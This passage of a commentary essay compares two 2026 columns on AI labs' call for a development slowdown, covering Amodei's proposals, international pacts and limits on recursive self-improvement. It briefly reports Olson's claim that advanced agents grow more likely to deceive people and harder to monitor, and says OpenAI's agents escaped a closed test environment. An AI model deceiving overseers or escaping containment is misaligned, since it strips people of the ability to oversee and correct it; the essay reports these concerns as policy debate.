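Someone can want governments to respond to a call for a slowdown without expecting extinction. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, and it would have been a crime if people had carried it out. Amodei's essay listed several dangers besides losing control of AI, including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Lee writes of "harms", which could cover all of these, so a reader who cared only about hacked banks and lost jobs could agree with all of his opening paragraph.

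Supporting an international pact doesn't settle whether Lee believed the warnings of catastrophe. Countries sign agreements on many matters that threaten no one's survival, and the narrow deals Chen described would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. But Lee did think the companies' request deserved an answer from the president, and that the answer it got was a bad one.

### Olson wanted Amodei to go further

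Olson's column appeared on 14 September, the day before Lee's. In 2023 she had treated vague talk of catastrophe as good advertising. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) is far more worried about the technology itself, though she still notes Amodei's "tendency to exaggerate". She argues that as AI agents grow more powerful, they become harder to monitor and more likely to deceive people. She writes that the dangers of trying to build superintelligence "may simply be too great".

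Amodei had said on television that he agreed with Coxon. Olson replies that if he truly did, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially its work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that improves itself. Researchers say they can do this work safely in a closed environment, but Olson answers that OpenAI's agents had just escaped from one. She regards Amodei's most concrete proposal, placing outside auditors in the labs, as a way to put off the decision.

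She cites the precedent of 1974, when leading biologists called a voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. She also mentions the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to give up uranium enrichment. These examples show that people can decline to pursue a dangerous technology, but in both cases they did so together or as part of an agreement. The examples support a pact of the kind Lee discusses at least as well as they support one company stopping alone, which would leave its rivals free to carry on.

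Olson's demand still has a practical advantage, because Amodei could act on it right away, whereas a pact needed the consent of two presidents who had just refused. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had also said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace themselves without new regulation. Olson wants them to use that power, but Sacks mentioned it to argue that the government needn't do anything.

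Both columnists take the call for a slowdown seriously, and neither is very worried about the economic cost of restraint. Olson thinks Anthropic could be extremely valuable if it mainly helped customers use its existing models, and Lee expects demand for data centers to continue. They disagree about who failed. Lee criticizes Trump for ignoring the companies, while Olson criticizes Amodei for asking others to solve a problem he was still making worse. Lee could accept her criticism and keep his own, but in his opening paragraph he doesn't ask the labs to stop anything.

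### After September

Lee soon went back to writing about products. By 24 September he had posted his two columns on Meta's Muse and a podcast interview about his career.

The labs became more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists five of these principles, including compulsory risk assessments, evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and a speed limit meant to prevent full RSI. The speed limit brings Amodei closer to Olson's position, although he wants a law that binds every lab and she wanted him to go first. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI wants to pace development too.

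These proposals begin to show what a slowdown would look like, which Lee had left open. They also fit his forecast for chipmakers fairly well, since a limit on AI systems building their successors wouldn't stop anyone from using existing models. There is no known column by Lee on either company's plans, so there is no sign that he has changed his mind, though he may have written about them for Bloomberg's subscribers.
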